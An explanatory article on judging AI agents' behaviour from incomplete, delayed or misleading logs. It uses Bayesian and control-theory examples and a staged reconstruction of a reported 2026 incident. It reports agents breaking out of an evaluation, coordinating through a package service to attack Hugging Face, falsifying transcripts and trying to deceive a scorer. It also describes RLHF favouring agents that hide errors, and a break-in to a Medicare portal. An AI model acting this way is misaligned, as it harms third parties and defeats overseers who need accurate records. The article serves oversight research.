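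The correction also assumes that reviewers keep working at the same speed. Suppose the company buys a better monitor and starts finding half of all incidents by the end of the week they occur in. At the end of week 4, the manager will know of ten incidents from that week. Dividing by the old share of 25% gives 40, twice the true number. In 2026, companies often discovered incidents in batches, when one incident prompted a search of old records. Delays measured in the spring would therefore have been a poor guide to how many June incidents OpenAI would find in August.

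Public reports can have different delays for different kinds of incident. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports under a new framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. They did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had known about it for more than a month. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on its "Slow Track", and the six reports came from faster tracks, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. A single correction for delay across all incidents would therefore underestimate recent harm to third parties. Those cases would need a separate correction, based on how long earlier ones took to appear.

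### Incidents that nobody finds

Even a perfect correction for delay covers only incidents that someone eventually finds. The 100% in the example's table means 100% of the incidents that reviewers ever find. An incident that nobody finds has no discovery date, so it doesn't affect the estimated delays. If agents caused 40 incidents a week and reviewers never found half of them, the manager would still calculate the same numbers.

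A company also cannot tell from four weeks of data how many incidents take seven months to discover, as Anthropic's January case did.

To estimate the hidden part, overseers have to search old runs without waiting for a complaint or an alarm. After finding the January case, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, overseers could only conclude with 95% confidence that the search finds more than about 47% of them. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search.

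### Estimating the present from an old record

An overseer often has to decide what to do before the missing records arrive. The last record describes a past state, so the overseer has to estimate the present state from it.

Engineers have a well-tested method for estimating the state of a system from noisy readings. Kálmán, who also introduced observability, published this method, now called the Kalman filter, in 1960. Between readings, the filter can only project its last estimate forward in time. It corrects the estimate when a new reading arrives.

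A cart on a track was last measured at 100 metres, with a standard error of one metre, and its speed at 2 metres per second, with an independent standard error of 0.1. One minute later, the best estimate of its position is 220 metres. The error in the speed has accumulated for 60 seconds, so the standard error of the position is √(1² + (60 × 0.1)²), or about 6 metres. After ten minutes it is about 60 metres. The uncertainty is greater still if somebody might have pushed the cart.

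In the filter's general form, a matrix *P* describes the uncertainty, and each step forward changes *P* to *APAᵀ + Q*. The matrix *A* describes how the system moves from one step to the next, *Aᵀ* is its transpose, and *Q* is the uncertainty that random disturbances add at each step. While no reading arrives, the uncertainty eventually levels off if the system tends to settle on its own. Otherwise, it can keep growing.

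Nobody has equations like these for an AI agent, but a rough version is still useful. Suppose an agent doing its assigned work has a 1% chance in any hour of starting something unauthorized. If the last record shows it doing its assigned work, the chance that it has since started something unauthorized is 1 − 0.99*ᵏ* after *k* hours. That is 1% after one hour, 21% after a day and 29% after 34 hours. A dashboard that keeps displaying the status from the last record would show "normal" at all three times.

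A late record should update the estimate for the time it describes. If the logs for the first 20 hours arrive at hour 24 and contain nothing unusual, the manager can restart the projection at hour 20. The last four hours remain unobserved, so the chance that the agent has strayed is about 4%. A manager who read the new logs as a description of the present would put that chance at zero.

Entries can also arrive out of order. Suppose the manager already knows that the agent used an access key at hour 22. Then an entry from hour 8 arrives, showing that the agent took the key from another team's folder. The manager has to put the older entry in sequence and reconsider everything that followed. This is difficult when the records lack times for individual actions, as METR's did.

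The 1% hourly rate in the example is an assumption, and the real rate probably isn't constant. Information Age reported that the agent that broke into the Medicare portal had just failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If agents are more likely to break rules when legitimate methods fail, a last record full of failed attempts is more worrying than one that shows steady progress. At a rate of 10% an hour, the chance that the agent has strayed within four hours is 34%, compared with 4% at a rate of 1%.

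### Diagnosability

Waiting for more records helps only if those records can reveal the problem. Sampath, Sengupta, Lafortune and colleagues (1995) worked out when records can do this in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems*. A discrete-event system moves from one state to another when a distinct event occurs, such as a login, a file transfer or a change of permissions. The overseer's log contains only some of these events, and faults are among the events it omits.

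A fault is diagnosable if there is a fixed number *n* such that, once at least *n* events have followed the fault, no possible history without the fault would produce the same log. The same *n* must work for every history in which the fault occurs.

Suppose an agent can copy another team's access key without leaving a record, then go on reading files and running tests, which the log does record. An honest agent could produce the same log however long the run continued, so the fault is not diagnosable.

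The company could add a log of who uses each key. If an agent that has copied a key always uses it within 50 events, and an honest agent never uses it, the fault becomes diagnosable with *n* = 50. If the agent may keep the key unused indefinitely, the fault is still not diagnosable. Even if many agents used the key immediately and were detected, the overseer could never conclude from a log showing no such use that no agent had copied a key.

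Sampath and colleagues also showed how to build a program, called a diagnoser, that applies this reasoning as events arrive. It lists every state consistent with the log so far and notes whether the fault would have happened on the way to each. It reports the fault if all the possibilities include it, and reports the result as uncertain if only some do. A fault fails the test if the system can loop forever while the log continues to fit both a faulty history and a fault-free one.

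This is a more modest aim than observability, which requires the overseer to work out the system's whole state. An overseer who only wants to know whether an agent copied a key may need just one extra log.

The limit *n* is measured in events, not hours. An agent that acts every ten seconds gets through 50 events in about eight minutes, while an agent that waits for long computations might take days. Any lag in the logs adds to this time. If the key server exports its log once a day, the overseer may learn of a copied key a day after the agent used it.

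Delays can also make a fault impossible to diagnose by hiding the order of events. Suppose an agent may connect to a live database only after a person approves the connection. An agent that connects first and gets approval afterwards breaks the rule. If approvals and connections are logged by separate systems, arrive at different times and have no reliable timestamps, the overseer receives one approval and one connection whichever came first, and can't tell whether the agent broke the rule.

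The theory requires a complete list of possible event sequences, and nobody can write one for a language model's decisions. It also assumes that the log never loses an event it is supposed to contain. It is most useful for the software around the agent, such as systems that issue keys, grant permissions and record approvals, because these follow fixed rules that engineers can write down.

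## When does missing evidence produce confidence instead of doubt?

Gaps in the records should usually make an overseer less certain, but in practice they often make the overseer more confident, and four mistakes commonly cause this. Overseers may treat a lack of reports as evidence of safety, count several reports of the same log as independent, mistake an indicator for the thing it indicates, or keep interpreting new data through a wrong model of how the records are produced. In each case, the reasoning would be sound if some assumption held, but the overseer has not checked that assumption.

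### Silence read as safety

Suppose a monitor emails a company's staff whenever it finds an agent misbehaving. Before seeing any results, the manager thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent is misbehaving every week. The monitor misses such misbehaviour in 10% of weeks and never raises a false alarm. Ten weeks pass without an email.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of misbehaviour (*M*) after this silence (*S*):

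P(*M* | *S*) = P(*S* | *M*) P(*M*) / [P(*S* | *M*) P(*M*) + P(*S* | not *M*) P(not *M*)]

If the monitor's misses are independent from week to week, it has a 0.1¹⁰ chance of missing a misbehaving agent ten weeks in a row. It never raises an alarm when no agent is misbehaving. The probability that an agent is misbehaving after ten weeks without an alarm is therefore 0.05 × 0.1¹⁰ divided by a number very close to 0.95, or about five in a trillion.

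This calculation assumes that an email from the monitor would have reached someone. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the alert channel was broken for all ten weeks, perhaps because the emails went to an abandoned address. If the agent was misbehaving, the chance of receiving no alerts in that time is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1¹⁰, or almost exactly 0.2. The probability of misbehaviour becomes 0.01/0.96, or about 1%, which is roughly two billion times the first answer.

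| Silent weeks | Chance of misbehaviour if the channel certainly works | Chance if it may be dead (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.52% | 1.45% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 1.08% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.0000000005% | 1.04% |

The first silent week lowers the probability of misbehavior in both columns. After the third, the right-hand column barely changes, and even a century of silence would leave it at 1.04%. A dead channel is silent whether or not an agent is misbehaving, so its silence is not evidence either way. After ten weeks there is about a 21% chance that the channel is dead, and if it is, the manager should still put the probability of misbehavior at the original 5%. Multiplying 21% by 5% gives the roughly 1% that remains.

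Even a one-in-a-million chance that the channel was dead would keep the probability of misbehaviour from falling below about five in a hundred million, or 10,000 times the first answer. A figure like five in a trillion therefore requires more confidence in the alert system than anyone is likely to have.

The floor can be higher if misbehaving agents are more likely to disable the channel. If the channel is not working 60% of the time when an agent is misbehaving, the probability of misbehavior cannot fall below about 3%. If misbehaving agents always disable it, the probability stays at 5%.

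A working channel doesn't remove the problem if the monitor makes the same mistake every week. A 10% miss rate could mean that the monitor overlooks any given misbehaving agent in one week out of ten. It could also mean that the monitor never recognises one kind of misbehaviour in ten, perhaps because the agent's reasoning leads it to classify the action as harmless. In the second case, the probability of misbehaviour falls to 0.52% after one silent week and stays there, because a monitor that misses an agent once will miss it every time.

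To get below the floor, the manager needs evidence whose likelihood depends on whether the channel works. A test alert that reaches staff would show that the channel had not been dead the whole time. A log of the monitor's activity would not show this, because a monitor can work perfectly while nobody receives its alerts. According to Mynavi News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that an internal monitor had kept running and saving its findings while its alerts no longer reached staff, a failure the company discovered the same day.

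The worst-case bounds for missing logs avoid this mistake, because they treat every unlogged run as possibly harmful.

### One log counted twice

A manager initially thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent read a customer database. If it did, there is a 10% chance that the log omits the access. Two analysis agents summarise the log. Each has an independent 10% chance of overlooking an access that the log contains, and neither ever invents one. Neither summary mentions the database.

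With only one summary, the chance that an access would go unmentioned would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. Bayes' rule then lowers the manager's estimate from 20% to 4.5%. If the manager treats the second summary as independent of the first and applies the 19% twice, the estimate falls to 0.9%. That is too low, because both summaries come from one log, and any access missing from the log is missing from both.

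The correct chance that neither summary mentions a real access is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1², or 10.9%, which puts the estimated probability of an access at 2.7%. The second summary helps because it may include a logged access that a careless first summariser missed. But even a hundred summaries would leave the estimate at 2.4%, because none of them can report an access that the log omitted. If the database's own log also has a 10% chance of omitting an access, independently of the agent's log, finding no access there would cut the estimate from 2.7% to about 0.3%.

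Multiplying the evidence from two reports is correct only if, whatever the truth is, an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. It can be hard to tell whether this holds. For example, an agent might write in its final message that it changed no customer data. An engineer copies the sentence into a ticket, a program counts the ticket on a dashboard, and an analysis agent cites the dashboard in a weekly report. The manager then has four documents that agree, but all of them rest on the agent's original statement.

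Engineers who combine sensor readings have the same problem. The Kalman filter, which estimated the position of the cart on a track, gives the right uncertainty only if it correctly accounts for how the errors in its inputs are related. Suppose two tracking stations each estimate the cart's position with a standard error of 2 metres, which is a variance of 4 (the standard error squared). If the errors are independent, the combined variance is 1/(1/4 + 1/4), or 2, and the standard error falls to about 1.4 metres. If both stations used the same sensor reading, the standard error is still 2 metres, but a filter that treats the errors as independent understates it as 1.4 metres.

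The error grows if the stations keep passing the estimate back and forth. After counting the same reading 100 times, the filter would report a standard error of 0.2 metres, although the real one is still 2. A new, independent reading with a standard error of 2 metres should then get half the weight in the next estimate, but the filter would give it only about 1%, so it would be slow to correct a wrong estimate.

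Covariance intersection is a known remedy for cases where nobody knows how two errors are related. Let *a* and *b* be two estimates, with uncertainties described by the matrices *A* and *B*. For independent errors, the combined uncertainty *P* satisfies *P*⁻¹ = *A*⁻¹ + *B*⁻¹. Covariance intersection replaces the sum with a weighted average:

*P*⁻¹ = *ωA*⁻¹ + (1 − *ω*)*B*⁻¹

The weight *ω* lies between 0 and 1, and engineers usually choose the value that makes *P* smallest. The combined estimate is *P*(*ωA*⁻¹*a* + (1 − *ω*)*B*⁻¹*b*). If neither *A* nor *B* understates its own estimate's error, *P* doesn't understate the combined estimate's error, however closely the two original errors are related.

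In the example with two identical stations, covariance intersection leaves the standard error at 2 metres, but it can reduce the average variance when each station is more precise in a different direction. Suppose one station locates a vehicle with a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and another has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in each direction, compared with an average of 5 for either station alone. The formula for independent errors would give 0.9, so covariance intersection gives twice the necessary variance when the errors really are independent.

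A manager could apply a similar rule to reports of unknown origin, averaging them in the way covariance intersection does until somebody shows that they have separate sources. If two reports would each divide the odds of misbehaviour by ten, averaging them divides the odds by only ten, while multiplying them divides the odds by 100.

### A lamp at Three Mile Island

An indicator can also work as its designers intended and still mislead its users. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A lamp on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, so the operators assumed that the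 valve had shut.

The lamp showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position, so it would have looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the valve and a drain the operators were using to remove water.

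They were removing water because of a second misleading indicator. The operators used the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, to judge how much water the whole system held. As coolant boiled, steam pushed water out of the reactor and into this tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators concluded that the system was too full and cut the flow of emergency water from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Investigators later found that if the operators had kept the emergency water flowing, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

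The control room equipment made such a mistake hard to discover. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The computer printer that listed the alarms ran more than two and a half hours behind events, longer than the valve was open. At one point it jammed, and some of the information was lost.

People come to trust an indicator like the lamp because it is nearly always right. If a valve sticks once in 1,000 operations, a lamp that shows only the command will match the valve's position 99.9% of the time but detect none of the failures. The command is a good proxy for the position only when the valve works, and the operator wants to check whether the valve works.

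Records of agents contain many proxies of this kind. Suppose a manager revokes an agent's access key, and a dashboard changes to "revoked" as soon as the request goes out. A program that the agent started earlier might still have an open session with the database. The "revoked" status shows only that the request was sent. The manager needs to know whether the agent can still reach the database, and can find out by checking the database's list of open connections.

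### More data and the wrong model

The operators at Three Mile Island had other readings that pointed to the open valve. A pipe carrying water away from the valve reached 285°F, and under one of the plant's emergency procedures, 200°F was a sign that the valve was open. But the pipe had often been close to 200°F before the accident because a valve leaked slightly. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, attributed the high temperature to heat left over from when the valve had opened.

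More evidence followed at 4:11, when an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, which surrounds the reactor. Shortly after 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the operators shut them down to prevent damage. The leak stopped only at 6:22, when someone closed the backup valve. People still dispute who suggested closing it, and one operator once testified that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to do.

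The operators' training had stressed the danger of overfilling the system, and each reading had an explanation that fitted what they already believed, so it would be unfair to call them merely stubborn. In statistical terms, they were interpreting new data with a model in which the valve was shut.

More data can make such a mistake worse. Recall the agents that delete data in 1% of runs and destroy their own logs in half of those cases, while 90% of all logs survive. An overseer assumes that logs go missing at random and calculates a 95% range for the deletion rate:

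| Runs | Surviving logs | Deletions in those logs | 95% range for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 5 | 0.2% to 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 50 | 0.4% to 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 5,000 | 0.54% to 0.57% |

With 1,000 runs, the range is wide enough to include the true rate of 1%. With 10,000 it excludes that rate, and with a million the overseer is almost certain of an estimate only slightly more than half the true rate. The range accounts for chance variation, which shrinks as data accumulate, but not for a wrong assumption about the missing logs.

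The surviving logs fit random losses and destroyed logs equally well, so applying Bayes' rule to them cannot favor either explanation. An overseer who starts with both in mind should remain unsure which is true. But an overseer who initially gives destroyed logs zero probability can never come to believe in them, because Bayes' rule multiplies that starting probability, and the result is always zero.

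Statisticians have shown that, under fairly broad conditions, updating concentrates probability on the models whose predictions are closest to the data, even when every model under consideration is wrong. Those models can still be far from the truth in other respects. The overseer becomes confident in a wrong model because it fits the data better than the other wrong models do.

More data helps when the right model is among those considered and its predictions differ from the others'. A few hundred test runs that delete dummy data could therefore help the overseer more than another million ordinary runs.

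### When the overseer's mistakes train the agent

These mistakes become more serious when developers also use the overseer's judgements to train the agent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour, and developers train the system to behave in the ways those people prefer. If people consistently overrate some behaviour because they cannot see all of it, training will encourage that behaviour.

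Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They represent an agent's run as a sequence of states, *s*, and its true value to the human evaluator as *G*(*s*). The evaluator sees only an observation, *o*, such as a log, and forms a belief, *B*(*s* | *o*), which gives a probability to each run that might have produced the log. The evaluator then judges the log by the average value of those runs, weighted by these probabilities.

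When the evaluator compares two logs, the larger the difference between these averages, the more likely they are to choose the log that seems better. Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgements of the runs themselves. With enough comparisons, it therefore learns how good each run looks, *G*ₒ(*s*), rather than how good it is, *G*(*s*), which is what the developer wants to know.

Lang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that installs two pieces of software in a terminal. After the first installation, the agent can skip the second, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that discards error messages. The evaluator reads a log of the results. If the log contains nothing about the second installation, the agent may have skipped it, or may have tried it, failed, and hidden the error.

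Suppose an attempt to install succeeds half the time and success is worth 4 points. Skipping the attempt is worth 0, a failure with an error message is worth −3, and a hidden failure is worth −4 because the user does not know about it. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent discarded errors. When the log is blank, the evaluator assigns a 50% chance to a hidden failure and 50% to a skipped attempt, so it values a blank log at −2.

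| Agent's choice | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt normally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attempt and discard errors | 0 | 1 |
| Skip | 0 | −2 |

The best choice is to attempt the installation normally, but training favours discarding errors. With these numbers, training would stop favouring this only if the evaluator thought that at least 75% of blank logs hid a failure. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of the example, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

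The theory defines two kinds of failure by comparing a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, with a reference policy. A run's overestimation error is how much better it looks than it is, and its underestimation error is how much worse it looks. One of the two is always zero. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and it also looks better to the evaluator. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's but its true value is lower too.

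Overjustification can occur when the evaluator is too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the evaluator finds tiresome to read. If the evaluator suspects that a blank log means the agent skipped the work, training favours turning on detailed logging anyway. The result is worse if the evaluator is too trusting. When a simulated evaluator believed with 90% probability that a blank log meant success, standard RLHF produced an agent that skipped the installation.

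The main theorem compares a policy that is truly best with one that looks best to the evaluator. If neither policy is best in both senses, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that *J*ₒ − *J* equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error, where *J* is a policy's true average value and *J*ₒ is its average value as the evaluator sees it.

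The policy that looks best has a higher *J*ₒ and a lower *J* than the truly best policy, so its difference *J*ₒ − *J* is larger. This larger difference requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation with a higher *J*ₒ is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower *J* is called overjustification. The theorem applies even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone.

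### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

A developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could try to correct for them. If a blank log makes the evaluator expect a 50% chance of hidden failure, the training system can treat their judgement of that log as a judgement of an even mix of cases with and without hidden failure. Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of their examples in which standard RLHF led to a bad choice. The corrected method led to the best choice in three, although they attributed one of these successes to luck.

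The correction fails when different preferences would produce identical feedback. In the installation example, the evaluator cannot tell whether a success came from a normal attempt or one that discarded errors. If they think the two are equally likely, their feedback reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success. An average of 4 points could mean that both are worth 4, or that a normal success is worth −6 and a success with discarded errors is worth 14. A training system that used the second interpretation would strongly reward discarding errors.

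Lang and colleagues describe this ambiguity exactly, using a matrix **B** of the evaluator's beliefs with a row for each possible observation and a column for each possible run. Multiplying **B** by the values of the runs gives the value the evaluator assigns to each observation. The kernel of **B** contains every change to the runs' values that leaves all these results the same. The ambiguity consists of the changes in the kernel that could also come from assigning rewards to individual states. If zero is the only such change, unlimited feedback determines the value of every run, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the best policy. The reasoning resembles Kálmán's test for observability, which also checks whether two different possibilities could give the same outputs.

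Without ambiguity, small errors in the developer's estimate of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But a correction can backfire when several sets of preferences fit the feedback. Lang and colleagues give a case in which some of those preferences lead to even worse behaviour than just trying to look good.

The proofs assume a finite number of world states and a single evaluator with fixed preferences. The main theorem also assumes that a given run always produces the same observation, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy that looks best. Real training may fall well short of that. Lang and colleagues admit that people don't make choices the way their model describes, but they consider the model optimistic and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. Their analysis also leaves out agents that write their own reports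 to the evaluator, as many coding agents do.

Another assumption is that the evaluator does not know which policy produced the run. If they knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its effects, their average judgement would be correct even if they saw none of the log. Gaps in the log therefore make the average judgement wrong only when the evaluator also has a wrong idea of how the agent behaves.

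An evaluator also can't realistically assign a probability to every possible history of a computer system. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether the tests pass. They cite an early experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and evaluators who mistook this for a grasp rewarded it. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could apply the reward to grasping, as the evaluators intended.

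In this version of the theory, each run has a list of true feature strengths and each observation has a list of believed ones. The evaluator multiplies each believed strength by how much they value the feature and adds the results. Suppose an evaluator gives 3 points for passing tests and 5 for an intact database, but sees only the test results and always assumes the database is intact. They score a passing run at 8 and a failing run at 5. A developer who knows about the assumption can work out both values from these scores. The developer can then give 3 points to a run that passes the tests but destroys the database, which the evaluator would score at 8.

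This would not work if the evaluator believed that the database was intact whenever the tests passed and destroyed whenever they failed. They would score the two outcomes at 8 and 0, and nobody could tell how much of the 8 came from the tests. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no such ambiguity. It is enough that every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum, possibly with negative weights, of combinations that the evaluator believes in after some observation. In the first case, the evaluator's beliefs are (1, 1) and (0, 1). They don't include "tests pass, database destroyed", which is (1, 0), but it equals the first belief minus the second.

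Lang and Forré's main results assume that the developer knows the evaluator's exact scores. From the first evaluator's comparisons alone, the developer would learn the 3-point difference between passing and failing tests, but not the value of the database. The theory also requires the developer to know the features and beliefs, which nobody can specify in full for a real person. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can sometimes replace the true one if it is complete and can represent every set of values and judgements that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but the proposal is preliminary and they have not tested it.

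## How did the account of the Hugging Face attack change as more logs arrived?

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well they can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the service they installed software packages from. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They broke into its servers and obtained private database records and code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

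Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. They visited three times and wrote a new draft after each visit. Their report's appendix describes what they had seen and believed at each stage, so it is an unusually good record of how an account changes as more logs arrive.

### Accounts from July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", which could mean one agent or hundreds. The company later recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face matched its own server logs with logs from an outside sandbox that the agents had taken over. These logs showed in detail what happened to Hugging Face, but OpenAI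 had the transcripts and the main message board.

OpenAI did not realise at first that its own agents were responsible for the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found out about the attack when it learned that the credentials no longer worked. OpenAI published its first disclosure on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

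On 29 July, Fortune (2026) gave a simple explanation of the motive, reporting that the models had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass ExploitGym.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, believed much the same when the investigation began that evening. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she lists five things she had wrong. She assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had launched several subagents. She had read that agents were "leaving notes" for each other, but thought this might be a garbled reference to the summaries agents write of their own earlier work. She thought the agents wanted the answer keys. She did not expect agents to sacrifice their own tasks to help others, or to go to great lengths to manipulate their transcripts. She was recalling these views a month later, but her list shows how much an informed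 outsider's early account could differ from the final one.

### Two visits with selected transcripts

The investigators' evidence grew in stages:

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Share of relevant activity in the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | A minority, later put at roughly 30% |
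| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A bit over 90% |

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts it had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they declined to draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data were or how OpenAI had assembled them.

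OpenAI explained on the second visit that it had found the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. An agent that stayed out of the attack would be less likely to match this search, so although the search is a sensible way to find agents that took part, it is a poor way to estimate what share of agents did.

On the second visit, the investigators decoded files the agents had shared, sorted the messages into categories and began tracing messages to the agents that wrote or read them. For several kinds of behaviour, they had checked only 10 to 30 transcripts on the first visit, and now they checked all 285. They also got a clearer view of how the agents reasoned about ethics. Agents often wrote in their chains of thought that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but they seldom stopped for that reason.

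This finding remained in the final report. A few clear transcripts are enough to show that some agents knew they were breaking the rules, even if most transcripts are missing. But the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, and they warned in their draft of 7 August that they could be missing important events.

Coordination is much harder to see in a partial set of transcripts. If the set covers 30% of the activity and each part is included independently, both sides of an exchange will appear only 9% of the time, and all four parts of a task that passes through four agents will appear less than 1% of the time. With 93% coverage, these figures rise to about 86% and 75%. The real transcripts were not an independent sample, so these numbers are only a guide, but they help explain why the investigators understood individual agents before they understood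 the group.

### How the investigators found the gap

The investigators could use the message board to work out how many transcripts were missing, because it held messages from agents whose transcripts they did not have. They could not have worked this out from the 285 transcripts alone.

On the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and judged that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They found the writers of only three of those 15 (20%) among their transcripts. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%.

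OpenAI later searched the transcripts more carefully for the writers of the same 15 messages and found six. The first search had therefore missed at least half of the writers that the transcripts contained, which made the transcripts look less complete than they were. Six out of 15 is 40%, with a range of about 16% to 68%, so it was still unclear whether the investigators had most of the activity.

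OpenAI then drew a larger sample of 2,000 messages and narrowed it to about 300 that clearly concerned attacking Hugging Face. It traced 25% of those to the 285 transcripts, with a 95% range of about 20% to 30%. This search probably missed some writers too, and on 12 August OpenAI put the share at roughly 30%. It also invited the investigators back to study a more complete set.

Tracing 30% of the attack messages can establish little about frequencies. Suppose half of the traced messages came from agents that wanted answer keys. Without assumptions about the other 70%, the worst-case bounds on the share among all attack messages are 15% and 85%.

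### What the third dataset changed

For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search. It looked for ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's location followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. This search found 1,196 transcripts. Adding the earlier set brought the total to about 1,300, so roughly 100 of the earlier transcripts had not matched the new search.

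The new rule selected agents that had used the board, whether or not they had attacked anyone, so the investigators could now estimate how common the attack was among the board's users. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

The fuller data also let the investigators count the agents properly. Agents signed their messages with names they had chosen, but the investigators had not been sure whether each name belonged to a single agent or a few agents kept changing names. With the larger set of data, they could trace almost any message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, and they found that a name usually referred to one agent. Willison considered the size of the group the biggest revelation in the final report.

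The investigators had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit, they could read the messages, which hadn't changed since the second visit, alongside the transcripts of the agents involved. They learned that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent, and usually referred to one that organised much of the work. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

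About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records. According to Cotra, the investigators discovered this on their second-to-last day.

Missing transcripts are probably not the main reason the falsified records were discovered so late. If the earlier 285 transcripts had been a random sample with the same 7% rate, about 20 would have contained falsified records, and the chance that none did would have been about one in a billion. The sample was not random, but METR also notes that an earlier search for deception had missed examples that the investigators found when they followed it up. They then searched specifically for tampering. All the cases they found were small and obvious, and they could not rule out subtler ones.

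By the third visit, the investigators had more transcripts, but OpenAI had also raised the limit on how much text their analysis agents could process, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The investigators had also had two more weeks to think and had spoken to more of OpenAI's researchers. The change in their account therefore can't all be credited to the extra logs.

### A revised motive

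The final report also gives a different reason for the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any ExploitGym task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face hoping to find information about this scorer. OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

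The investigators had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for joining, and label every motive they found:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' work | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

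When the analysis agents had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

The July explanation was therefore incomplete, but it had some basis, since most of the agents that joined in that hour showed some interest in solutions or in records that might contain them. The bigger mistake was to treat this interest as the main reason, which made the attack look like an attempt to copy answers. The final account instead describes a large joint effort to deceive the system that the agents thought would grade them.

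OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* appeared on 26 August, the same day as METR's report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI had seen their drafts and drew on their work, so the two reports are not fully independent evidence where they agree.

### The completeness check

The investigators did not want to assume that a larger dataset was a complete one, so they repeated their test on the 1,300 transcripts:

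1. They set aside the board entries that were pieces of files. The 1.2 million entries contained about 6,000 files, each split into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and about 63,000 ordinary messages.
2. They drew 100 ordinary messages at random from those posted between 7 and 13 July.
3. For each message, an analysis agent searched every transcript for the action that had posted it. If the first search failed, the analysis agent tried other methods.
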